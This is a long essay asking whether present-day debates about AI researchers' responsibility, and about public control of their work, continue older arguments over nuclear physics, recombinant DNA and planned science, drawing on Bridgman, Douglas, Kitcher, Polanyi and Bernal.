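# Whether the responsibility and control of AI researchers continue older debates about the responsibility of scientists

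## The two questions and what it means to call them continuous

Since at least the 1930s, scientists have argued about whether they are responsible for what other people do with their discoveries, and about whether society may direct or restrict their research. Physicists had this argument over the atomic bomb and biologists had it over genetic engineering, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are having it now. Some people see the AI debate as the same argument about a new subject. Others hold that AI research is a special case to which the earlier answers do not apply. Choosing between these views requires careful use of terms, because people on both sides often treat two different questions as one.

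### Responsibility and control

The responsibility question is what individual researchers owe to others for the foreseeable results of their work. Mieg (2022) points out in *The Responsibility of Science* that responsibility is a relation in which someone is responsible for something to someone else. To answer the question fully, one therefore has to identify a person, an outcome and the people to whom that person must answer. The control question is who, if anyone, may direct, slow or restrict research, and by what right. That authority might be a funding agency or a city council.

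In a chapter of the same book, the philosopher Hans Lenk quotes two German Nobel laureates in physics. Rudolf Mößbauer said in 1994 that "you have no responsibility at all" in basic research, which is done to understand something with no particular application in view. Klaus von Klitzing said that basic research "cannot be banned". Mößbauer was answering the responsibility question and von Klitzing the control question, so either could be right even if the other was wrong.

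The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes a case in which the two questions do have different answers. In *Constraints on Free Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he considers research into whether racial groups differ by nature in intelligence. He supposes a society where one group already lives worse than the rest, partly because people once thought its members naturally inferior, and where many still half believe it. Findings that seem to confirm the belief would revive it and reduce public support for the group, while findings against it would change little. The evidence will probably be indecisive, with the odds close to even, but a biased public will treat it as nearly conclusive. Under these conditions the group can expect only harm from the research, and Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it.

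He then rejects the conclusion that the state should ban the research. A ban would feed the suspicion that officials were hiding an unwelcome truth and let the banned researchers pose as heirs of Galileo. He calls demanding a ban "a further, illegitimate, step". On this view, a scientist who went ahead would be to blame for doing the research, even though nobody had the right to forbid it.

Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, replies that Kitcher's preferred remedy, restraint through the scientific community's own standards, is open to the same objection as a ban, and that human rights law may justify some limits. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) attacks Kitcher's premises. Neither reply merges the two questions. If Victor is right, the answers agree in this case, but she still needed a separate argument about law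 and rights to get from the claim that research is wrong to the claim that it may be limited.

Wrong conduct might also be off limits to the authorities for more than one reason. *Defending the right to do wrong* bases the protection on personal autonomy, because people need some protected choices, including bad ones, to lead lives of their own. Kitcher's reason is that a ban would make matters worse. His protection is less secure, since it lasts only as long as that is true. Conversely, the authorities may control people who have done nothing wrong, as when a city inspects every laboratory that handles a risky organism.

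The questions of responsibility and control are separate, but the answer to one can affect the other. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that somebody has to think about the consequences of research while it is under way. If scientists decline, outsiders must do it for them, and outsiders can do it only by taking over decisions that scientists value making themselves. Scientists who deny having any such responsibility therefore strengthen the case for outside control. Seeing responsibility and control as linked in this way is fairly recent. According to the International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2021), scientists and policy-makers after the Second World War thought freedom and social responsibility were in direct conflict, and only in this century came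 to treat them as belonging together.

### Three tests of continuity

Two debates are continuous when they pass three tests:

- The people in them ask the same questions.
- The same arguments keep their force.
- The same means of restraint work.

The main ways to restrain research are to withhold results, pause the work, refuse to take part, or place it under public control. The opposing view to continuity, the special-case claim, is that AI research differs from earlier science in a way that changes what researchers owe or how others may control them.

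The debates easily pass the test of questions, since a physicist in 1939 and an AI researcher in 2026 can both wonder whether to publish a result. The test of force is harder to pass, because the same argument can become stronger or weaker as the facts change. For example, researchers often argue that if they refuse to do the work, someone else will. The strength of that argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else really would do the same work, and this varies by field and year. Means of restraint depend on still more practical facts. A government can gain some control over bombs by controlling the supply of uranium, but it gains no comparable control by guarding something that anyone can copy. Debates may pass one test and fail another, and the results may differ between the responsibility question and the control question.

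*The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller 2022) recounts a smaller version of this dispute in computer ethics. In 1996 Walter Maner argued that computing had produced unique moral problems, because they would not have arisen without the technology, or not in so altered a form. Deborah Johnson expected in 1999 that computer ethics would merge into ordinary ethics once computers became an unnoticed part of life. James Moor predicted in 2001 an outcome between the two, with ethical theory "recognizable but reconfigured". Maner's standard for uniqueness is lower than the one the special-case claim has to meet, since a problem that could not exist without a new machine may still have an old answer.

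### From planned science to modern AI

The control question became prominent first. In the 1930s the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted society to plan science to meet its needs, and the chemist Michael Polanyi answered that scientists must choose their own problems. From 1935 the Soviet state favored Lysenkoism, a doctrine that rejected genetics, and thousands of scientists lost their posts, their freedom or their lives. Advocates of free science contrasted it with Soviet-style state planning. Despite this rhetoric, according to the International Science Council, curiosity-driven research declined in the second half of the century.

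Nuclear physics then made the responsibility question just as prominent. *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, sets out the dates. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus, in Berlin in December 1938. Before September 1939, scientists in at least five countries had realized that it might make a weapon and had begun talking to their governments. During 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold their results. The American bomb program, the Manhattan Project, was formally established in June 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them. The International Science Council calls the use of the bomb a watershed. Until then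 scientists' accepted duties, such as honest reporting and open criticism, had been mostly to one another, but afterwards they argued about their duties to everyone else.

Biologists faced both questions at once, without a war. In July 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to agree to a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to draw up safety rules, and the US government issued guidelines in June 1976. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held public hearings and in February 1977 adopted an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines.

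In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the new automatic machines with the atomic bomb. AI took its name from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. But the early machines could do little, and the ethics of AI became a field of its own only recently. Müller dates its first conference to 2012. The present dispute centers on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached at the time. AI researchers have had seventy years since their field was named, compared with the few years physicists had between discovery and catastrophe, but the systems that now worry people are much newer.

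An AI researcher in 2026 may be a professor, a doctoral student, a government evaluator or a company employee, so job titles are a poor guide to who counts. The term sensibly covers anyone who designs, trains or tests AI models or investigates how they behave, including the engineers who run large training jobs and the people who work on safety. It leaves out those who only sell or use the finished product. Most frontier work happens inside a few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, counts the dominance of private industry among the main differences between AI and nuclear technology, which states controlled from early on. For most frontier researchers, then, the employer already controls the research day to day, before any government acts.

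### How an argument from history works

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb or recombinant DNA usually argue that AI shares certain features with the earlier case, so it will turn out the same way, or would if people did the same things. This conclusion follows only if the shared features produced the earlier outcome and nothing about AI prevents them from doing so again.

The Baruch Plan shows why that condition matters. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body should own or run all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed. One explanation, which Hatz takes from a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If so, other countries are likely to respond similarly to a proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Cold War tension,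 worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics all reduced support for the plan. If they are right, a fairer plan might have failed too, and the lesson for AI is less clear. The two explanations can support different advice for negotiators today, even if the historical facts are not in dispute.

Kitcher applies the same check to Galileo. Defenders of research on racial differences like to compare themselves with him, as bold inquirers who challenge the beliefs of their age. Both defy official opinion, but Kitcher answers that Galileo opposed something nearly everyone believed, and powerful biases made his conclusions hard to accept. The modern researchers oppose what people profess in public, while many people privately lean their way, so bias now favors their conclusions.

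The claim that AI is a special case must pass the same check. Even a long list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons does not invalidate a comparison unless at least one of those differences interferes with whatever produced the earlier result.

### What the nuclear comparison has yielded

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about governing AI. She sorted them by problem: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety regulation at home.

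Her authors reach different conclusions about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts at secrecy had at best limited or ambiguous success, though they probably made physicists more alert to the uses of their work. Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that a leading AI developer could not count on keeping its ideas from rivals, so nobody should put off safety research until powerful AI is close. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy itself can damage deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation needs.

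They also disagree about international control. Boudreaux and colleagues treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, while Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the ideas behind it, arguing that new technologies may need solutions of that size. Many authors discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Supporters point to standards and inspections, but critics cite the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software, which changes fast and leaves no stock of material to count. Mauricio Baker thinks verification may be manageable if inspectors focus on computer chips. Authors agree more about domestic regulation, and several want developers to manage risks before harm occurs, as nuclear plant operators must.

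The choice of episodes varies as much as the lessons. Some authors study 1938 to 1945, when scientists foresaw a bomb that did not yet exist. Others study the diplomacy of the late 1940s, Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" program, the non-proliferation treaty, a missile treaty, power-station safety or nuclear liability law. Early works tended to focus on the 1940s and recent ones on later institutions. Hatz suggests that this shift reflects the speed of AI's development. It may also reflect authors choosing precedents for the policies they want, such as an inspectorate or Cold War deterrence, since eighty years of nuclear history contain a precedent for almost any proposal.

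Hatz still defends the comparison because it supplies concepts, helps identify what will not work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. They are fair reasons to read nuclear history, but they give little support to continuity. Niels Bohr was able to propose international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, which shows that serious people once considered the idea but leaves open whether it would work for AI. Hatz's sample also consists of works written to find lessons, so it could hardly show that there are none. Nearly all of it concerns the control question, and apart from the work on Szilard, the review contains little about an individual researcher's obligations.

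### More than Los Alamos and Asilomar

Hatz et al. acknowledge a further weakness, which is that nuclear history happened only once and nobody can rerun it with one feature removed. The nearest substitute is to compare several cases and see whether the outcome changes when a feature does. Aidinoff and Kaiser give similar advice to policymakers, who they think rely too heavily on a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project or the Asilomar meeting. They recommend drawing several comparisons at once and noting where each one fails.

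Their own less familiar example is the polygraph, or lie detector. An American judge refused to admit its results in a murder trial in 1922, and courts remained wary of it, but employers did not. By 1983 a congressional research office estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year, despite thin evidence that the device worked. The rule held in the setting it was written for while the technology spread elsewhere. Someone who knew only about the bomb and Asilomar might not think to look for this pattern in AI.

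A comparison with several cases can also match different parts of AI research to different precedents. The Manhattan Project needed vast industrial sites, whereas biologists could do recombinant DNA work at a laboratory bench in a city. Training a frontier model is closer to the Manhattan Project in this respect, since it takes many specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. Once a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, others can copy them without repeating the training. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, find no direct nuclear parallel to that step.

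Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from their cases that self-policing by researchers has rarely if ever been enough, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory. But their three main episodes are all largely American, and in each the technology left the laboratory. Aidinoff and Kaiser say much less about research that scientists quietly gave up, where self-restraint would have been most likely to work.

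## Whether a researcher answers for what others do with the work

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, gave the best-known defense of the view that scientists do not answer for what others do with their discoveries. He presented it in Boston in December 1946, the year he won the Nobel Prize, in an address called "Scientists and Social Responsibility". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, reprinted it in March 1948 with comments from other scientists. The same issue carried a lecture by Bridgman's former student J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

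### Bridgman's argument

The case for limited responsibility has three premises, although few of its defenders rely equally on all of them:

1. Researchers cannot foresee how people will use what they discover.
2. Other people choose those uses.
3. Society has given scientists the task of finding the truth, and a duty to police the uses would interfere with it.

If all three are true, the user is to blame for a harmful use, not the discoverer. Bridgman cared most about the third. He held that understanding nature requires all the mind's powers, so limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter are "unthinkable". He also complained that society had no right to impose on scientists alone a duty that it spares other people whose work can be misused, such as steelworkers, who aren't expected to find out what becomes of their steel.

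In *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, Jalloh (2024) sets out Heather Douglas's two readings of this argument. On the strong reading, knowledge is worth pursuing whatever harm it causes, which hardly anyone believes. On the weak reading, scientists who had to answer for every result would discover so much less that society would lose more than it gained. Jalloh adds his own reading, on which only the values of science count while someone is doing science, though the same person may have other duties as a citizen.

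Bridgman's conduct best fits Jalloh's conclusion that he accepted responsibilities that scientists took on voluntarily and resisted those that society tried to force on them. In February 1939 Bridgman announced that he was closing his laboratory to visitors from totalitarian states. Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, called this a magnificent protest but expected it to backfire. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under extreme pressure, and the results contributed to the type of bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Before the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about whether a bomb could make the ocean explode. He feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that scientists had dismissed this danger on weak grounds. In 1955 he signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which called on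 scientists to meet and assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction.

That makes Bridgman more consistent, but it weakens his argument as an answer to the responsibility question, because an objection to compulsion is about control. Even if society has no right to make scientists think about the uses of their work, scientists who refuse to do so may still be acting wrongly.

How well the premises hold up also depends on the researcher. Bridgman's argument treats all researchers alike, but they differ in what they can foresee and in who makes the later decisions. One might be a nuclear physicist in early 1939 who has just read that uranium atoms can split. Another might be a university researcher about to publish a general method in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A third might be training a company's next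 frontier model.

### What researchers can foresee

In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, a 1947 lecture printed in the *Bulletin*, Oppenheimer (1948) maintained that no scientist can judge what research will eventually do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He doubted that taking responsibility for the fruits of one's work could achieve much, because it never had. But he did not wish to excuse physicists entirely, and said that they had "known sin".

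Even committed defenders of free research would probably accept a limit to the claim that consequences are unpredictable. Kitcher imagines a study showing that a mixture of ordinary groceries would explode with more force than the bombs of 1945. Everyone can see that the only likely applications are terrible, so even those defenders may agree that the scientist should stop. If they do, they accept that predictability is a matter of degree, and they need some way of deciding how much foresight to expect from a researcher.

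Douglas takes a standard from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. People are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one unknowingly but should have known better. Her example is someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. If the fire spreads, that person was negligent if they never thought about the danger, and reckless if they thought about it and went ahead anyway. Failing to foresee a harm therefore excuses a scientist only if a reasonable colleague would not have foreseen it either. Douglas thinks it is easier to establish what a reasonable person would foresee for scientists than for most people, because scientists belong to close communities that discuss the implications of their work all the time, including when they argue for its importance.

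In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, whose own experiments had first broken up atomic nuclei, dismissed the idea of drawing useful power from atoms as "moonshine". By this standard, a physicist who believed him was not negligent. In January 1939 physicists still did not know whether a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Experiments in Paris and New York that spring indicated that it would, and physicists in several countries were soon talking to their governments about weapons. By then a specialist could no longer say that a bomb was unforeseeable, although nobody knew whether one was practical. Such uncertainty does not remove the duty to think about a risk, since risks are uncertain by definition.

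Someone who publishes a general machine-learning method is often in a position closer to that of the physicist of 1933. When Google researchers published the transformer, the design most large language models use, in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation. They could not reasonably have listed the ways people would use it nine years later. This excuse is weaker for more specific methods. A researcher who improves face recognition knows that police forces will be interested. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had already objected to speech recognition research in 1976, partly because governments could use it to monitor conversations.

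Employees at frontier companies have much less of an excuse. People start using a new model as soon as the company releases it, and the main kinds of misuse are well known. Developers test their models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and publish reports on the results. Many of the researchers themselves think there is a real chance of catastrophe. They cannot foresee which customer will commit which crime, but a physicist in 1939 could not have foreseen Nagasaki either. Since they know about the risk, the charge they have to answer is recklessness rather than negligence. A risk is reckless only if it is unreasonable, and the benefits of the model could justify it, but the researchers have to give that justification. On this premise, they resemble the physicist of 1939 more than colleagues in their own field who publish methods.

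Technical knowledge still lets researchers foresee only some of the consequences of their work. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told scientists that unless the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing, several more states would have bombs within six years and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty. A partial test ban followed in 1963. The arms race continued and more countries acquired the bomb, but no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945. Snow was right that plutonium was fairly easy to make, which physicists knew from experience, but his forecast also depended on how governments and armies would behave, and physicists had no special knowledge of that. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they predict how societies will use their models. This is a reason to state their confidence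 carefully, but it does not excuse them from considering the technical dangers that they understand better than anyone else.

### What other people decide

The second premise is probably the most popular. When war broke out in Europe in 1939, Time's *Science & War* reported that scientists felt no guilt if "men of bad will" used their discoveries to kill. Two months after Hiroshima, Bridgman applied this premise to the atomic bomb in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945), assigning responsibility for the weapon to the government and people who had called for it.

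But although Roosevelt made the decision to build the bomb, scientists had first raised the idea with him. In August 1939, nearly three years before the Manhattan Project began, Albert Einstein wrote to him that such a bomb might be possible. Oppenheimer later said that physicists felt responsible for suggesting atomic weapons, as well as for supporting and achieving them. The second premise works less well for researchers who propose a use to a government or an investor than for those who discover something and leave others to notice its uses.

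In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, the mathematician Jacob Bronowski (1956) defended Einstein by arguing that scientists have no authority to decide as a group what the nation does with an invention, because voters choose members of Parliament, not laboratory staff, to make policy. In his view, Einstein acted correctly because he gave the facts to an elected leader and left the choice to him. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, made that choice himself. Bronowski thought that people who say scientists should have kept a discovery secret are asking them to behave like Fuchs.

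Unlike Bridgman, Bronowski did not think scientists could go back to work with a clear conscience. He said they had acquiesced in the abuse of science, partly because governments had bought them with salaries and invitations to important meetings. He believed they were free to decline work they thought immoral, and had a duty to do so. They also had to explain to voters what science made possible, because voters could not choose properly without understanding the choices. He complained that even Churchill, who approved the British atomic project while saying he was satisfied with existing explosives, had no idea what it meant to multiply an explosion by a million.

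Bertrand Russell took a similar position in *The Social Responsibilities of Scientists* (1960). He argued that citizens with a special skill have a public duty to do what they can to ensure that their skill serves the public interest. He admitted that scientists could not fully prevent the misuse of their knowledge, but thought they could reduce it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, in remarks about Russell that Humanists UK reproduces, said scientists have this duty because they are competent to warn society of the dangers.

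Snow went further and called the division between those who make tools and those who use them a moral trap. He had spent twenty years as a government official and said he had been losing the ability to say no. He thought scientists' knowledge gives them a responsibility greater than a citizen's and different in kind, because they must say what they know even when it makes them unpopular. Allen Astin, writing in Physics Today in 1957, thought the difference was mostly one of degree.

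Astin's view gives a better reply to Bridgman's complaint about fairness. Bridgman could fairly object to a duty that only scientists had, but Astin's covers everyone who understands a danger better than other people, including an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge. Scientists meet that condition more often. The steelworker does not meet it, because he does not know where the steel is going. Bridgman came close to accepting this in his 1950 book. As quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that scientists can appreciate some parts of the relation between science and society better than anyone else, and that if they do not insist on them, nobody will.

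A duty to warn is still much weaker than full responsibility for what others do with the work. A physicist in 1939 could not build a bomb alone, and getting from a journal article to Hiroshima took years of work, huge factories and the orders of two presidents. Those later choices relieve the physicist of most of the blame for the bombing, but they don't excuse decisions the physicist made alone, such as whether to publish where German colleagues would read the article and whether to tell the authorities.

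Someone who publishes a general machine-learning method also has a good excuse if others freely choose to do harm with it, as long as the author had no particular reason to expect this. Thousands of strangers may adapt the method, and the author cannot supervise or even identify them. A shopkeeper may likewise sell matches to strangers, but not to a customer who has just announced a plan to burn down a house.

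The employee's position is different because some of the people who make the later choices are colleagues. The company decides whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also watch for misuse and cut off customers, which no physicist could do with a published equation. An individual engineer has only a small part in these decisions and should bear less of the blame. Still, the employee knows who will decide and roughly what they intend, and is helping them on purpose. The second premise also fails if a model does serious damage that no user requested, because there is no later human choice to blame. Employees might answer that someone else would do the job if they left, but that argument would apply even if they were fully responsible for the results.

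### Whether finding the truth is enough

Oppenheimer stated the third premise when he wrote that a scientist's true responsibility is "to the integrity and vigor of his science". George Harrison, dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly argued in the 1950s that a true fact cannot be bad, and that people must accept truths as they come instead of picking the ones they like.

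Nobody disputes that scientists have duties of this kind. Douglas calls them role responsibilities, which people acquire by taking up a position, and her examples include reporting data honestly, answering serious criticism, reviewing colleagues' papers and training students. She disputes the claim that they cancel everyone's general duty not to be reckless or negligent. A role usually adds to the duties a person already has. Parents, for example, owe their children special care but still have the same duties to everyone else.

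Some roles exempt people from a duty. A defense lawyer who learns of a client's past crimes need not report them, although most people would have to. Douglas explains that this exemption works only because the legal system gives other people, such as police and prosecutors, the job of uncovering crime. Science has no equivalent group that follows each stage of a project and considers its consequences in the scientist's place. Ethics boards do part of this for experiments on human subjects, but they usually review a study at one stage, and many consequential choices come later, when researchers adjust a method or decide how to interpret the data. Readers of the final paper may never learn about those choices.

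She also denies that knowledge is worth more than everything else. If it were, people would hand over their children for experiments with toxic chemicals, because that would be the best way to learn their effects. Even before anyone turns it into a product, knowledge can change how people see themselves and what they feel free to do. This is partly why the biologist Robert Sinsheimer rejected the defense that society decides how knowledge is used.

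Douglas's most dramatic example supports less than she needs. Before the first bomb test, Bethe investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. Douglas rightly observes that only people inside the project could have raised and settled this question. But the danger was an accident in the scientists' own experiment, so the example does not address the harder question of what scientists owe when someone else later makes a deliberate choice. Jalloh similarly argues in Bridgman's defense that nobody could learn anything from a test that killed all the observers, so even a scientist who cared only about knowledge would check. Douglas does show that the general duty applies to scientists, but how far it covers other people's actions depends on how foreseeable those actions are and how much control the scientist has over them.

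In defending Bridgman, Jalloh also accepts that people may have duties in capacities other than that of scientist. A physicist who lets political hopes affect a measurement is doing bad physics. But even if only scientific values should count when weighing the evidence for a theory, someone still has to decide whether to make the measurement and whom to tell about the result. That person is a citizen, and perhaps an employee, as well as a scientist. Responsibility covers what the person owes in all these roles, so excluding moral values from the evaluation of evidence does not settle the question.

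Kitcher argues against the idea that pure research is automatically exempt from responsibility for how others use it. He reasons that only the researcher's aims could make research pure, since companies employ people who study basic questions, universities employ people who develop products, and research done out of curiosity often turns out to be useful. But a researcher's aims can be mixed. Kitcher imagines a line of scientists who work on cloning, from an embryologist who only wants to understand development to a breeder who only wants better pigs, with no obvious point at which pure research stops.

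Kitcher then considers a researcher whose aims really are pure, such as a chemist who is fascinated by the structure of a molecule and has no interest in what industry will do with it. If it is very hard to see any application, the chemist may ignore the matter. But if a little curiosity would reveal that others are about to use the results harmfully, a chemist who claims to care only about the structure is guilty of self-deception at the very least. Kitcher quotes Tom Lehrer's song about the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, in which von Braun sends rockets up and leaves it to another department to care where they land.

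On Kitcher's account, research therefore counts as pure only when the researcher can justify ignoring its applications. Under the third premise, scientists instead call their work pure first and then claim the exemption. Kitcher thinks some work, such as the most abstract theories of particles and forces, would probably qualify. Even harmless research needs some justification, because the people and money it takes could have done more good elsewhere.

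This "myth of purity" argument puts the burden on researchers, but it gives little guidance about how hard they must look for applications before ignoring them. Douglas's question about what a reasonable colleague would have noticed provides much of that guidance. Together they excuse a nuclear physicist in 1933 but hold the same person to a higher standard by the summer of 1939.

The premise hardly describes the employee who trains a frontier model. A company hired this person to build a product, and it often keeps the resulting knowledge secret. Bridgman wanted to protect independent scientists from organizations that would direct their work, so his defense was not meant for such an employee. Some company researchers do study basic questions, such as how a trained model represents what it has learned. Because the purity of research depends on its aims, they may call their work pure as fairly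 as a professor can, but like other researchers they would still have to pass Kitcher's test.

### Promises in machine-learning papers

Researchers who develop general machine-learning methods seem to have the best claim to doing pure science, since their papers may contain only mathematics and test scores, but many such papers also include claims about how useful the method will be. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) calls statements about a method's social benefits or practical abilities "social claims", and argues that researchers should state them openly and defend them with evidence. A 2014 paper on face recognition, for example, described its system as approaching human performance. Good scores on a standard collection of photographs do not establish that such systems are reliable in police work, and a face-recognition error later led to the false arrest of Robert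 Williams, an American.

Their proposal exposes an inconsistency in the argument that researchers cannot foresee how their work will be used. Researchers who promise better medical care when they apply for funding have already predicted how others will use their method, so they cannot claim that its uses were unpredictable when someone asks about harm. The defense that the work is pure science can be just as selective. Kou and colleagues cite an analysis of research calls from the US Department of Defense, in which the label "basic research" often obscured a military purpose, even though anyone answering such a call knows that the Department is interested in the work.

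Kou and colleagues consider three objections. The first, a version of Bridgman's third premise, is that machine-learning researchers' job is to build models that perform well, that they have no training in social questions, and that making them answer such questions would restrict free inquiry. Kou and colleagues reply that there is a middle ground between doing nothing and becoming a social scientist. They also point to the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who objected to drug trials that used uniform groups of patients and ignored differences of sex and race. Their pressure led researchers to develop a second valid way to run trials, closer to ordinary medical practice. This is good evidence that outside demands can improve research, but the activists were patients with a direct interest in particular trials. When a researcher is still developing a general method, there is no such obvious group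 to raise objections.

The second objection is that researchers could delete the promises and leave only the technical results. Kou and colleagues think this would change little, because funders, reviewers and employers reward useful work and would read a promise into the paper anyway. This is a plausible description of the field, but it is the weakest of their replies as an argument about responsibility. Authors who say plainly that they have tested a method on one set of images, and do not know whether it works anywhere else, have done much of what anyone could ask, and it would be harsh to blame them for a reader's enthusiasm.

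The last objection is that the path from a general paper to a harm is too hard to trace, so the people who build and deploy systems should worry about harm instead. Kou and colleagues answer that nobody can call the path untraceable before trying to trace it. They do not trace one themselves or show that the 2014 paper contributed to Williams's arrest. But their main demand does not depend on finding one. An author can be at fault for making an unsupported claim even if nobody acts on it, just as a doctor can be at fault for recommending an untested drug that the patient never takes.

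They want researchers to collect the social claims that papers make, sort them into types, and work out what evidence each type needs. Some claims might need a test on standard data, while others would require observing the system in use. Papers could then include diagrams that connect every claim to its support. This is far less demanding than predicting every use, and it falls within the ordinary scientific duty to report honestly, which Bridgman also accepted.

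Most of this is work for the field as a whole. Douglas (2018), in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, holds that even the minimum duties of the scientific community are more demanding than those of individual scientists. An author who spends a year studying how hospitals use a method may lose out to rivals who publish higher test scores. A conference can remove that disadvantage by asking every author for such a study. For over thirty years, a conference on innovative applications of AI has looked for deployed systems with measurable benefits. Kou and colleagues find that its papers usually offer more varied evidence for their social claims than papers at the leading machine-learning conferences.

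## Freedom of research against public direction

Bridgman objected less to responsibility than to compulsion, which scientists in Britain were already arguing about before the war. J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, believed that society wasted science by leaving it unplanned. He made the case in a short essay, *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938), and published a book with the same title in January 1939. Michael Polanyi attacked the book within the year. Their dispute is about the control question, and Polanyi's side became the standard defense of letting scientists choose what they study.

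### Bernal's case for planning

Bernal started with suffering that people could already have ended. He argued that there was no technical reason for anyone to go hungry, and that most disease came directly or indirectly from poor food and living conditions. In his view, these evils continued because people lived under outdated political and economic systems. The Spectator (1939) thought this passage might serve as a text for the entire book. Other evils, such as diseases not yet understood, called for new research. Bernal wrote that starving such research of money was only one step removed from starving people.

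He also thought that scientists who ignored the purposes of their work would lose their freedom, because other forces in society would use them as tools and so destroy the spirit of free inquiry. This fear was reasonable in 1938, when governments across Europe were rearming.

Bernal pictured scientists cooperating, not taking orders from a planner. He wrote that they already work for a common purpose without a superior who forces them to, because each depends on the others and takes honest advice from them. He called this communism and wanted the rest of society to copy it. Polanyi would have accepted much of this as a description of how scientists work together, but he and Bernal disagreed about whether such cooperation could continue once a public body had a plan for the results. Bernal's essay does not explain what should happen to a scientist who hears the advice and decides to work on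 something else, which is the case that matters most for the question of control.

### The Society for Freedom in Science

The Oxford zoologist John Baker had also criticized Bernal's book in 1939. The following year he wrote to 49 scientists to propose a society, and in 1941 he, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley drew up five propositions that every member had to accept. A pamphlet by the Society for Freedom in Science (1953) prints a later version. The society's members held that knowledge has value apart from its uses, and that science can flourish only where scientists are free to do research and publish it. They also held that universities should appoint scientists and spend research money without outside control, that university scientists should choose their own problems, and that scientists in free countries should help colleagues elsewhere win or keep the same freedom.

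The pamphlet is a partisan history that blames the fashion for planning on a Soviet delegation to a London congress in 1931. It complains that Bernal compared pure science to solving crossword puzzles and that the journal Nature refused to print the aims of the Society for Freedom in Science. Opinion moved the society's way after the war, partly because of news that Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist behind the Soviet campaign against genetics, had defeated his opponents. By 1953 the society had 224 members, less than half its earlier number, probably because many thought the work was done. Bridgman was its American representative.

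The society asked for less freedom than its name suggests. In its propositions, it claimed free choice of problems for scientists at universities and similar bodies, but not for those in industry. Even a university could advertise for someone to join a team working on a set problem, and a scientist who accepted and then left the team could not expect to keep the job.

### How science coordinates itself

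In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argued that central planning must fail even when the planners mean well. If scientists stopped hearing about one another's results, he reasoned, each could continue for a while with the problems already in hand, but these would run out and research would stop. People shelling peas together, by contrast, would shell just as many if each worked alone. He concluded that scientists must be coordinating their work, even though nobody directs them.

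Michael Polanyi compared scientists to helpers assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among the helpers would fail, because few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together. Giving every helper a complete copy of the puzzle would be little better than having the best helper work alone. The helpers do best when they all work on one puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others see which moves have become possible, and whoever is in the best position makes the next one. A supervisor who chose every move would limit the group to what one person could do.

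Scientists learn about one another's work by reading publications. A chemist might read that a colleague has made a new compound and notice a question that she can now answer with her own training and equipment. Polanyi compared published results to prices, which let buyers and producers adjust to one another without a plan. Prices also give people a reason to economize, whereas scientists choose their problems carefully because they want to do well by the standards of their profession.

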